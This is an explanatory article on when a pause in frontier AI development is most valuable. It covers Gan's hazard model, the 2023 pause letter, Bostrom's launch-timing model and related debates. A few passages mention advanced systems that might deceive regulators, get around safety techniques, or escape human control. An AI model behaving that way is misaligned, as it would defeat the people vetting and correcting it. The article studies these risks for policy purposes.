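# When a Pause on AI Development Is Most Valuable: Timing, Industry Momentum and the Incentive to Defect

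## What a pause is and why its date matters

A pause on AI development is a halt to the work that makes the most advanced AI systems more capable. It lasts for a set time or until some condition holds, and safety research may continue in the meantime. Supporters want a pause to give researchers time to learn to control the systems they build, and governments time to set up bodies to oversee them. How much that time is worth depends on when the pause happens. Researchers would study very different systems during six months in 2023 than during six months just before the arrival of AI that outperforms every human scientist.

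### The basic terms

Developers make an AI model by *training* it. A computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it does well on a huge body of examples. Training takes *compute*, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The economist Li Gan has modelled several ways of slowing AI down. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) splits a laboratory's compute among three uses. *Inference* runs finished models for paying customers. *Capability research* trains stronger models and looks for better methods. *Safety research* tries to make models less likely to cause harm, for instance by getting them to pursue the goals their developers intend (alignment). All three uses compete for the same chips, so a pause on capability research frees compute, and someone has to decide where it goes.

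*Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled humans, and *superintelligence* means AI well beyond the best humans. Definitions of both terms vary by author.

Much of AI research is software engineering, and AI models write software, so better models speed up the work that produces their successors. The full version of this loop, in which AI systems build stronger AI systems with no human involved, is called *recursive self-improvement*. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's position in September 2026 was that this had not begun, although its agents could already finish some research tasks that would take a skilled person several days.

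The *takeoff period*, when this loop matters most, runs from the point when AI can automate the engineering of AI to the point when it surpasses top human experts in every field. Gan uses an estimate of 18 months if nobody slows down, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project. In Gan's scenario, frontier AI takes about 15 months to cover the lower half of the capability range and only about 3 to cover the upper half, because compute keeps growing and each model speeds up work on the next.

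### What stops, who stops, for how long, and until when

Any proposal for a pause has to settle these four points. The best-known one, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023), did so in a few sentences. It called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched the letter, and its first supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. More than 31,000 people have signed it.

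The letter called for a halt only to training runs above a threshold, not to AI development in general. Laboratories were to keep making existing systems safer and more reliable, and to use the time to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit. A pause can also be broader, covering small experiments and the search for better algorithms, or narrower, covering only the release of models and not their training. Anthropic paused some of both in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

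The effect of a pause also depends on what work continues during it. In Gan's scenario, safety knowledge grows about twice as fast as usual if the laboratory moves its idle research compute into safety work, and half as fast as usual if it gives all its compute to customers. Two pauses that look identical from outside could therefore differ about fourfold in how fast safety knowledge grows.

The letter called for "all key actors" to pause, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. A pause that leaves out some activities, developers or countries is a *partial pause*. The extreme case is a *unilateral pause*, in which one developer or country stops while its rivals carry on.

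Proposed pauses range from weeks to decades. The letter called for six months. In Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario that Gan (2026) uses as a test case in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, halt frontier development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The Future of Life Institute's September 2025 statement sets a condition instead of an end date. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely, and strong public support. An end date is easy to check but may arrive before the safety work is finished. A condition avoids that problem, but somebody has to judge when it is met, and it may never be met.

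*Pacing* stops short of a full halt and means developing AI more slowly than possible, either by slowing down or through short pauses. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each firm picks a speed from zero (pausing) to one (racing), while safety advances at a fixed speed between the two. The leading firm runs no risk of disaster if it stays level with safety, but once it gets ahead, the danger lasts until safety catches up, even if the firm stops. If safety advances at half of racing speed and the leader is ahead by a year's worth of racing, catching up takes two years. So a late halt has to be long, at least if safety research advances at the same rate whatever the leader does.

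### What makes a pause valuable

The main benefit of a pause is a lower chance of catastrophe, which in Gan's papers means losing control over AI. Economists describe such dangers with a *hazard*, the probability that disaster strikes in a given month if it hasn't already. A hazard of 1 percent a month adds up to a probability of about 11 percent over a year. Gan divides the hazard into two parts. *State hazard* comes from keeping a model of a given strength in use, and it grows with the time spent at that level. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger model that nobody understands yet, and it grows with the capability gained. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts. State hazard continues, but safety research gradually reduces it. The rate of reduction depends on the *safety yield*, the protection that a month of research produces.

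A pause also has two drawbacks. The first is that it delays whatever good AI would do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose when to undergo dangerous surgery. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient may die first. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 31 million in six months, and an aligned superintelligence might prevent many such deaths. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, and his conclusion depends heavily on that choice. Anyone who also counts future generations has reason to accept much longer delays for a small reduction in the risk of extinction.

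The other drawback of a pause is that a developer who pauses alone loses ground to its rivals. A developer's *lead* is the number of months since it was where its nearest rival is now. The rival's *catch-up time* is how long it would need to catch up if the leader stopped today. In Gan's scenario, the lead is 6 months but the catch-up time is 12, because a follower who learns partly by copying slows down as the gap closes.

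In Gan's scenario, a takeoff period without a pause carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Suppose the laboratory pauses for six months at the very start, keeps safety research at its usual share of compute, and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. The model in use is still weak, so using it for six more months adds little danger, while the new safety knowledge reduces nearly all of the danger to come. Gan's formula then gives a probability of about 57 percent. If the same pause comes at month 17, the probability rises to about 86 percent, because the model in use is already dangerous and only about half of the original hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce. A pause of this kind does harm if it comes after month 15.9.

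These figures rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, and nobody has measured the quantities behind them. Gan cites other forecasts that put the overall risk at 25 percent or much lower. The ranking of the two dates also depends on safety research being as productive on weak models as on strong ones, an assumption many people in the field reject. Bostrom recommends nearly the opposite approach in many of the cases he considers, which is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment.

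### How the date became the issue

The March 2023 letter drew objections even from people who shared its signatories' fears. Later that year, Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate among forecasters, activists and others who all thought AI dangerous, and the organisers could not find anyone to defend a plain six-month pause. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten, sorts the positions into five groups, which differ mostly over when a pause should start and what should end it.

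The letter asked for a *simple pause*. Critics thought this would be useless, because companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. They also thought it might do harm. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and developers would use all the accumulated computing power at once when it ended, causing a sudden jump instead of gradual progress. This accumulation is called an *overhang*, and it can consist of better methods as well as hardware. The companies that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the rest.

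Supporters of a *surgical pause* kept the idea of a short halt and proposed timing it for the months just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers would have the most advanced models to study. The pause would last a little less than the leader's margin over its rivals. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for almost two years. The proposal's weakness is that nobody may know when that moment has come or how large the margin is.

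Others thought six months was too short, whenever the pause began. David Manheim wanted a *regulatory pause* that would last until there was an agency able to vet frontier models much as drug regulators vet medicines. Rob Bensinger defended a *total stop* because he thought advanced systems might deceive any regulator or be too dangerous even to test. A total stop could perhaps last a few decades, until ordinary computers became powerful enough to train dangerous models.

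Nora Belrose argued against a pause. She expected development to move to countries outside the agreement, where laboratories would be less careful, and she thought alignment research needed advanced models to work on. Matthew Barnett added that a temporary halt might be hard to lift, as some supposedly temporary bans on other technologies had been.

Whether 2023 was too early for a pause is still in dispute. Dario Amodei thinks it was, though he heads Anthropic, which would have had to stop development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause "made little sense" then because the models could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce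 the danger. In 2023, alignment researchers told the blog Astral Codex Ten that they still had their hands full with GPT-4. Only a handful were asked, but their answers suggest that extra time would have had some use even then.

By late 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had joined Amodei in endorsing restraint in the form of pacing. But in November Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in an essay quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

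### Four questions about any date

*How close are developers to dangerous systems?* In Gan's scenario, three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of the takeoff period. A pause that comes slightly before those months can still be in time, but one that comes slightly after them may be worse than no pause. The best time to pause also depends on whether stronger models make safety research more productive and whether anyone can tell in advance when the dangerous period begins.

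The best date for a pause depends partly on how hard the industry is to stop. AI development has *momentum*, meaning the money, infrastructure, customers and political support that make it harder to halt as it grows. A date that would be ideal for safety research is of no use if by then no government or company can stop development.

A pause is less complete if compute keeps growing during it. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, it quadruples during a one-year pause. A laboratory that once needed half its compute to follow its original research path would then need only an eighth. It might put the rest into safety, or it might use all its compute to move faster and undo much of the delay.

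Each party to an agreement has to worry about *defection*, in which another party continues or secretly resumes development while the rest hold back. The parties are protected by the *response window*, the time they have to discover a secret advance and respond before it becomes decisive. In Gan's scenario, this window shrinks as a pause goes on, because compute keeps growing and a defector needs fewer months to reach the frontier where the others stopped.

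## What a month of pause buys at different dates

A month's pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by giving researchers time to learn something that makes every later model safer, and raises it by exposing the world to existing models for another month. The pause is worthwhile if the first effect is larger than the second, and the balance shifts as development goes on. Gan has turned this comparison into a formula for the value of a month's pause at any date in the takeoff period. The inputs are illustrative judgements rather than measurements, so the formula is more useful for showing what that value depends on than for making predictions.

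### How capability and danger grow

Gan follows a single leading laboratory and rates its best model on a scale from 0, at the start of the takeoff period, to 1, at its end. Forecasters call the starting point the Automated Coder. The laboratory moves up this scale faster when it puts more compute into capability research and when its current model helps more. Quadrupling the research compute doubles the speed. For the same compute, research goes ten times as fast with a model at the top of the scale as with one at the bottom.

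At full speed, the laboratory spends half its compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers. Its total compute grows eightfold in 18 months, which by itself makes research almost three times as fast. Better models multiply that by ten, so research ends up 28 times as fast as it began. After six months the laboratory has covered about a tenth of the scale, and after a year about three tenths. It passes the halfway point only at month 15.1.

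The monthly hazard, written λ, depends on the model's capability F, the speed of progress and the stock of safety knowledge S:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of running a model of capability F for a month, and k is the step hazard of each unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge, S, lowers both in the same proportion. Gan measures S by the protection it gives, so every 0.69 units added halves both hazards. In the main scenario the safety yield is constant, so a month of research at the usual 5 percent share adds 0.0861 units whether researchers work on a weak model or a strong one. This removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

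If the laboratory takes twice as long to cover the same stretch of the scale, its step hazard is half as large each month but lasts twice as many months, so the total step hazard stays the same. Its total state hazard doubles, because it runs each model for twice as long. Under this equation, going slowly would therefore do only harm if the extra months produced no safety knowledge.

On the full-speed path, the hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, even after counting the safety knowledge gained on the way. A hazard of 1.20 lasting one month would mean a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. State hazard and step hazard contribute equally throughout.

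### The value of one month

Suppose the laboratory halts capability research, carries on with safety research, and afterwards resumes exactly the path it would have followed. Let m be the safety knowledge it gains per month of pause and A the cumulative hazard that still lies ahead. Let w be the hazard of standing still, which is just the state hazard of the model in use. The new knowledge removes a fraction of roughly m from everything ahead and so saves mA, while waiting costs w. The net value of a month is

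v = mA − w

At the start of the takeoff period, all the danger is still ahead. A 75 percent probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) = 0.75. The first model is fairly harmless, with a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. A one-month pause therefore reduces cumulative hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235, or about 0.117. It removes about fifty times as much hazard as it adds, and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

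A 12-month pause saves less than twelve times as much as a one-month pause, because each month removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard and leaves less for the next month to remove. Gan's exact formula replaces the length of the pause, d, with a number of effective months, (1 − e^(−md))/m, which is 7.48 for a 12-month pause. The pause therefore reduces cumulative hazard by 7.48 × 0.117, or about 0.875, from 1.386 to 0.511, and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 40 percent. Only 0.018 of the remaining 0.511 comes from the year of waiting.

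The 40 percent is one of the scenario's inputs rather than a finding, and Gan chose the value of m that reproduces it.

The idea of weighing safety gained against exposure is older than this model, and Bostrom uses a version of it. In its simplest form, the only decision is when to switch on a superintelligent system. Each year of waiting raises the probability that the system would be aligned, but also leaves humanity exposed to dangers, such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, that an aligned system could prevent. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the probability of alignment grows by a larger fraction per year than the yearly chance of destruction from those dangers. If research cuts the chance of misalignment by 10 percent a year and the background danger is 0.1 percent a year, the best time to switch the system on is when the chance of misalignment has fallen to about 1 percent. If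 the background danger is 1 percent a year, the best time is when that chance is about 9 percent. A government that fears its own destruction in a war faces more background danger than humanity as a whole, so it has reason to take the risk of switching the system on sooner.

In that simple case, the danger of waiting comes from outside and stays constant. All the danger from AI comes at a single moment, so it is never too late to stop while the system is still off. Gan's laboratory, by contrast, faces some of the danger at every step, and the model it keeps running gets more dangerous as it advances.

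### Why later months are worth less

The table applies Gan's formulas at five dates, assuming safety research keeps its usual share during the pause. The last column gives the probability of catastrophe if the laboratory pauses for 12 months from that date and then resumes its old path.

| Start of pause | Hazard ahead (A) | Saved per month (mA) | Cost of waiting (w) | Net value (v) | Catastrophe with a 12-month pause |
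|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| Month 6 | 1.344 | 0.116 | 0.005 | 0.111 | 43% |
| Month 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

The value of a month's pause falls over time for two reasons. The laboratory has already been exposed to some of the danger that new knowledge could have reduced, so A shrinks. The model it would keep running during the pause has also become more dangerous, so w grows. Between the start and month 17, the reduction in danger from a month's research falls by about half, while the danger from waiting rises almost eightyfold. The growing danger from waiting accounts for roughly three quarters of the total decline in value.

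The decline is very uneven. Waiting six months before pausing lowers safety by only 3 percentage points, and even a pause at month 12 provides most of the benefit of one at the start. The value then falls sharply within about four months, turning negative at month 15.9. Gan finds that earlier months are worth more, but the practical lesson is mostly to avoid pausing too late. In this scenario, a government that is unsure of the date loses little by stopping six months too soon but can make things much worse by stopping two months too late.

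Starting a pause before the takeoff period would therefore add almost nothing to the value of a month. The danger from waiting is already close to zero at month 0, so even if weaker models posed no danger, the value of a month could rise only from 0.117 to at most 0.119. That gain would disappear if research on weaker models were even slightly less useful. "Earlier" in Gan's result therefore means earlier within the last 18 months before AI overtakes human experts. The result gives hardly any reason to prefer a pause years before then, though there may be other reasons, such as the difficulty of stopping later.

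The value of an early pause depends heavily on how the laboratory uses its compute. If it moves its idle research compute into safety work, a month of pause at the start is worth 0.255, and a 12-month pause leaves a 15 percent probability of catastrophe. That probability is about 57 percent if all its compute serves customers instead.

But this choice hardly changes the last date at which a pause still helps. A pause stops helping at month 16.7 if the idle compute goes to safety and at month 14.8 if it all goes to customers. Under the formula, a pause helps as long as the danger of standing still, divided by the danger ahead, is smaller than m. That ratio is about 0.2 percent at the start, 5 percent at month 15 and 28 percent at month 17. Once it is rising that fast, doubling the productivity of safety research extends the latest useful start date by less than a month.

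### Which numbers are judgements

The scenario's main figures (18 months, 75 percent, and a 40 percent risk of AI takeover under strict regulation) come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group offers them "for the sake of example", as estimates that imaginary risk assessors might make, and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan uses a 12-month pause because the group also estimates that China would take about a year to catch up.

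The 40 percent figure needs the most care because the whole estimate of safety productivity rests on it. The AI Futures Project gave it for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk every month and the government caps that risk. Gan treats this as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the very start, with compute held constant, but the two policies are quite different. Under the risk cap, a company that caught its model misbehaving would withdraw it until it had a remedy. Companies would also have reason to choose safer but more expensive designs and to pay for closer monitoring. If some of the fall from 75 to 40 percent comes from measures like these, a month of research is worth less than Gan's 8.3 percent.

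Gan supplies the remaining inputs. Some have support outside the model, such as the doubling of compute every six months, which roughly matches the growth of training compute since the early 2010s. Others are assumptions. *Agreements Have a Clock*, the companion paper, lists among them the equal split between state and step hazard and the share of danger in the upper half of the capability scale. The claim that three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months therefore comes partly from Gan's assumption that the upper half of the scale holds three quarters of the danger, and partly from the growth of compute and research productivity, which makes AI cross that half in three months.

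The 75 percent starting risk does not affect the ranking of dates. If every hazard in the scenario were smaller by the same factor, A and w would shrink together, and v would still reach zero at month 15.9. With a starting risk of 25 percent, one of the lower forecasts that Gan cites, the 12-month pause at month 0 would leave a risk of about 10 percent, and with a starting risk of 5 percent, it would leave about 2 percent. The pause prevents much less harm in these cases, which matters when weighing it against lost benefits.

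Changing the other inputs one at a time in Gan's formulas moves the break-even date by a few months at most. If safety research were only a quarter as productive and the danger at full speed stayed the same, the break-even date for a pause at the usual safety share would be about month 13. If the danger were spread evenly over the capability scale, the date would be about month 15. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, because an AI that is still under control by then could help align its successors. If a quarter of the danger came afterwards instead, more of it would remain for a late pause to reduce, and the date would move to about month 16.4.

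The length of the takeoff period is a larger uncertainty. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's published median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months, but their 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. In a version of the model with a 36-month takeoff period, an immediate pause is still the best choice when the safety yield is constant. A government in that scenario would have much longer to act, though it might not know that it had the extra time.

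Gan favors early months, but the AI Futures Project wants most of the slowing to come late in the takeoff period. It is confident that strict pacing should begin at roughly the Automated Coder stage, which is month 0 in Gan's model. It wants more slowing later because moving too fast is more dangerous then, and because smarter models would be more useful for safety work, which would mean a rising safety yield.

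The second reason, that danger comes late, is weaker than it looks. A laboratory that pauses early still faces the later danger, and in Gan's model the knowledge from an early pause reduces that danger just as much as knowledge from a late pause would. A late pause also leaves a dangerous model in use for months. Late danger favours a late pause only if something else is also true, for instance that early research fails to carry over to stronger models or that moving fast is itself dangerous.

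### If safety research achieves nothing

The worst case for a pause is that researchers learn nothing useful during it. Then m is zero, and the formula reduces to the hazard added by waiting. A twelve-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard, which raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to just under 76 percent. The same pause at month 15 raises it to more than 86 percent. Even someone who doubts that safety research works should therefore expect an early pause to add little to the risk of catastrophe.

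These figures still depend on the assumption that the laboratory resumes exactly the path it left. Gan calls this the *repeated-path benchmark*, and it simplifies the calculation by leaving out compute growth during the pause. If the laboratory again spends half of its now larger compute on capability research, it will move through the remaining levels faster than it would have without the pause.

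In Gan's model, a pause in which nobody learns anything can still reduce the danger if progress is faster afterwards. The laboratory then spends less time at each later level, and so less time exposed to models that are powerful and poorly understood. For a 12-month pause at the start, waiting adds 0.028 of cumulative hazard, as before, but the faster climb afterwards removes 0.201, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. The advantage disappears if the pause starts after month 12.8, and a pause at month 15 raises the probability by 7.7 points.

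This gain offers little comfort, because it comes entirely from rushing through the dangerous levels, and most people who worry about an overhang expect a rush to make things worse. Under the same accounting, pacing can also increase the risk. Gan considers a rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of compute and raises safety research to 25 percent, so that the takeoff period lasts 30 months. If safety research works as well as the scenario assumes, the rule cuts the probability of catastrophe by about 59 percentage points. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises that probability by 5.4 points, because the laboratory spends longer at every level, including the most dangerous ones.

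These results depend on the assumption that step hazard is exactly proportional to speed. Someone who thinks rapid progress is dangerous in itself would reject that assumption, and therefore also the idea that a useless pause can make the world safer.

### Danger that grows with time or with progress

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) use a more general model of technology and survival to examine whether speed matters in itself. They draw the same distinction as Gan but call the two dangers *state risk* and *transition risk*. With state risk alone, faster progress tends to be safer because a civilisation that passes quickly through a dangerous level of technology spends less time in danger. If it stops at that level for good, it faces the same hazard every year until a catastrophe eventually happens.

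Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the transition risk at any moment is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, speed has no direct effect on the total risk, as Gan assumes for step hazard. If ζ is greater than 1, running two risky experiments at once is more dangerous than running them one after the other. If ζ is 2, for example, making the same progress at half the speed halves the total transition risk, even if nobody does any safety research.

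What a pause can achieve depends on ζ. If ζ is 1, extra time helps only through what people learn or put in place during it. If ζ is greater than 1, slower progress itself reduces transition risk, but a full stop followed by a sprint can lose that benefit. A laboratory that pauses for a year and then uses its accumulated compute to move faster than before would face more transition risk than one that never stopped. It would face the same risk if it resumed at its old speed, and less if it spread the delay over the whole period. A high ζ therefore favours pacing, or a pause with a speed limit afterwards. Gan's calculations do not test this case, and nobody has measured ζ for AI.

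Trammell and Aschenbrenner are sceptical of slowing technology down in general. They argue that faster growth would probably lower the total risk or leave it unchanged if governments regulated well. Part of their reasoning is that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so growth leads them to protect themselves properly sooner. In the abstract of the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

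This objection to a temporary pause is weaker than it may seem. They consider technology as a whole over an unlimited future, and a rule against permanent stagnation has little bearing on whether to stop one technology for a year. Their slides also include a case in which acceleration is disastrous, where protective measures improve on a fixed timetable whatever happens to technology. Humanity then has some chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows slowly enough to keep the total risk over all time finite. With faster growth, the total risk has no limit and that chance falls to zero.

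Gan's scenario with a constant safety yield is close to that case. Safety knowledge grows with the months spent on it, however capable the models are, so more months mean more protection for everything that comes later. If protection depended mainly on progress in AI capabilities instead, because good safety research needed advanced models to study or to do the work, months spent at low capability levels would be worth much less.

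## Whether stronger models make a pause more productive

In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research provides the same protection whether researchers work on a weak model or a strong one. Many people who want to pause late disagree because they think researchers will learn much more per month once they have a model close to AGI. In their view, an earlier pause uses up time that would be more productive later.

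### The argument for waiting

The argument rests on three claims.

1. *Researchers need the dangerous kind of model to study.* A model too weak to deceive anyone cannot show whether a method for catching deception works. Before AGI exists, researchers can study its precursors and develop theory, but as Bostrom points out, they do not know which algorithms and architectures will produce it.
2. *Stronger models can do safety work.* They can write code, run experiments and look for flaws in other models, so the same human researchers get more done.
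3. *Early findings may not carry over.* A technique that works on today's models may fail on a successor that works differently or is clever enough to get around it.

If these claims hold, a month of research near AGI produces more knowledge than a month of earlier research, and more of that knowledge still applies to the models that matter. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, also places its halt late, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. But waiting is justified only if late research is better by enough to outweigh the risk already taken by then and the greater risk of keeping a stronger model in use.

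### Bostrom's late pause

Bostrom calls his focus on people now alive a *person-affecting* standpoint. These people have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that an aligned superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence now or never, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97 percent (1 − 40/1,400).

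The more realistic choice is when to launch. Each year of delay costs the lives of about 2.5 percent of existing people, but safety research lowers the risk that the launch ends in catastrophe. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ the rate after a successful one (0.0007), and r the rate at which research lowers the risk (0.105 if the risk falls by 10 percent a year). Under Bostrom's formula, life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk has fallen to

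p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

The table applies the formula to a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the best launch date | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% (already below p* of 69%) | none |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The optimal wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate pace. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little, and if it is very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. Bostrom's refinements, such as giving less weight to distant years or more weight to the old and the poor, move the date earlier or later, but long waits remain the exception.

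The case for a late pause comes from a version of Bostrom's model in which safety research progresses unevenly. In Phase 1, before AGI is ready to deploy, safety research advances at a moderate pace. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause after the system is ready but before it is deployed. It starts with what Bostrom calls a *safety windfall*, because researchers can run the actual system under controlled conditions, probe it for failures and use its abilities in their own work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about a year, then several years at roughly the Phase 1 pace, and very slow progress after that.

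A simple example shows why this produces a short pause. Suppose the risk falls at a yearly rate of 90 percent for three months, 50 percent for the next year and 10 percent from then on. A starting risk of 20 percent drops to 11 percent after three months and to 5.6 percent after fifteen. Progress then slows, which raises the risk worth accepting from 3.4 to 19 percent, so the best choice is to launch. A starting risk of 50 percent also gives a fifteen-month pause, although 14 percent of risk then remains. The pause shrinks to three months if the starting risk is 5 percent and grows to about three years if it is 80 percent. These rates are made up, but Bostrom's own scenarios follow the same pattern, and the best pause often lasts months or a few years.

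The windfall also gives existing people a reason to hurry through Phase 1, because safety progress is faster afterward. This is why Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his cases, AGI would normally arrive after five years, and the best launch date is 1.3 years from the start.

A finished system also lets researchers test how dangerous it is. Bostrom considers a decision-maker who thinks the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to about 64. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results rather than a fixed date, but the rule only helps if the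 people in charge are willing to act on a failure.

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Companies may put their effort into paperwork that doesn't improve safety, or an exemption for national security may push the work into military programmes. A brief pause could also become permanent if officials think "not today" whenever the launch date arrives, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water.

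### Objections to hurrying

Olle Häggström, a mathematician who has written on AI risk for years, objects in *Full speed ahead!* to Bostrom's choice to study existing people first and leave future generations for later work. He thinks this lets Bostrom deny recommending haste while policymakers read the paper as a case for it. He also doubts that the calculation reflects what existing people want. Many care about their descendants and humanity's survival, and he expects most would find it absurd to accept even a small risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a thousand-year life. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

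Even a modest concern for future people can justify a much longer wait before launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, existing people do best by waiting 8.8 years, which gives them a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait almost 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 16 percent.

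Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk in his model can also stand for the share of humanity that dies, so a plan certain to kill half of humanity counts the same as a 50 percent chance of killing everyone. Most people would call the first plan monstrous, and anyone who cares whether humanity continues should think the second is worse. In reply to critics, Bostrom has said that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the numbers match. He has also said he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it may be one part of a sounder view, and that governments come closer to it than to equal concern for all possible future people. These are reasonable grounds for studying the view, but they do not show that the best pause stays short once future people count.

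The objections apply to rushing through Phase 1 and keeping the pause short, but not to the windfall. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would want the fifteen months in the example above as much as anyone, but would not launch at a risk of 5.6 percent. With a background danger of 0.1 percent a year, this person would again wait until the risk fell to about 1 percent, which would take about 17 more years. They would also have little reason to rush through Phase 1.

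### How much better late research has to be

Gan tests the same idea by looking only at the probability of catastrophe, which avoids the dispute over whose lives count. In each of four cases, the laboratory stops for 12 months, moves its idle research compute into safety work and then resumes its old path. In two cases, the safety yield triples between the start and the end of the takeoff period. In two, half of what researchers know at the start no longer applies to the final model. Gan adjusts the hazards so that every case begins with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Like the rest of the scenario, these numbers are illustrative judgements.

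| Safety yield at the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best start | Cut in probability, pausing at month 0 | Cut, pausing at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

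Tripling the yield does not change the best time to start a pause, because the yield rises with capability and the laboratory spends most of the takeoff period near the bottom of the capability scale. At month 12, research is still only about 1.4 times as productive as at the beginning. It becomes twice as productive only in month 16, by which time much of the danger has passed and the model in use is already dangerous.

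When the yield of research rises over time, adding knowledge loss makes it better to delay the pause. A month of research at month 9.2 produces about 22 percent more knowledge than one at month 0, and about 14 percent more of it survives to the final model, for a total gain of about 39 percent. Little of the danger falls in the first nine months, so the laboratory gives up little by waiting. Even so, waiting lowers the final probability of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent.

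A planner who doesn't know which case is true therefore has reason to favor an early pause. Pausing at month 0 adds about 3 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe if the yield rises and knowledge fades. Waiting until month 9.2 adds about 9 points if the yield is constant and knowledge lasts, since Gan's formula then gives a probability of 24 percent instead of 15.

Bostrom's windfall could be much larger than a tripling. If findings last and safety keeps its usual share of compute, research during a pause at month 12 would have to be about one and a half times as productive as usual to match a 12-month pause at month 0. At month 15, it would have to be nearly four times as productive. After about month 16, no increase in productivity would be enough, because the danger still ahead would be smaller than the danger the early pause would have removed. In Gan's scenario, even a very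 large windfall comes too late if it arrives with the finished system.

Bostrom's and Gan's models differ so much because they treat a powerful but undeployed AI system differently. Bostrom assumes that the AI risk comes at launch. He allows that near-AGI systems could make the world more dangerous in other ways, but even doubling the death rate only moderately shortens the pauses in his model. In Gan's scenario, much of the danger comes before the final system exists, and the state hazard alone reaches about 0.6 a month by the end. If a laboratory could seal off its strongest system while researchers studied it, a late pause would be much safer than Gan's figures suggest. The case for pausing late therefore depends at least as much on containment as on how productive research becomes.

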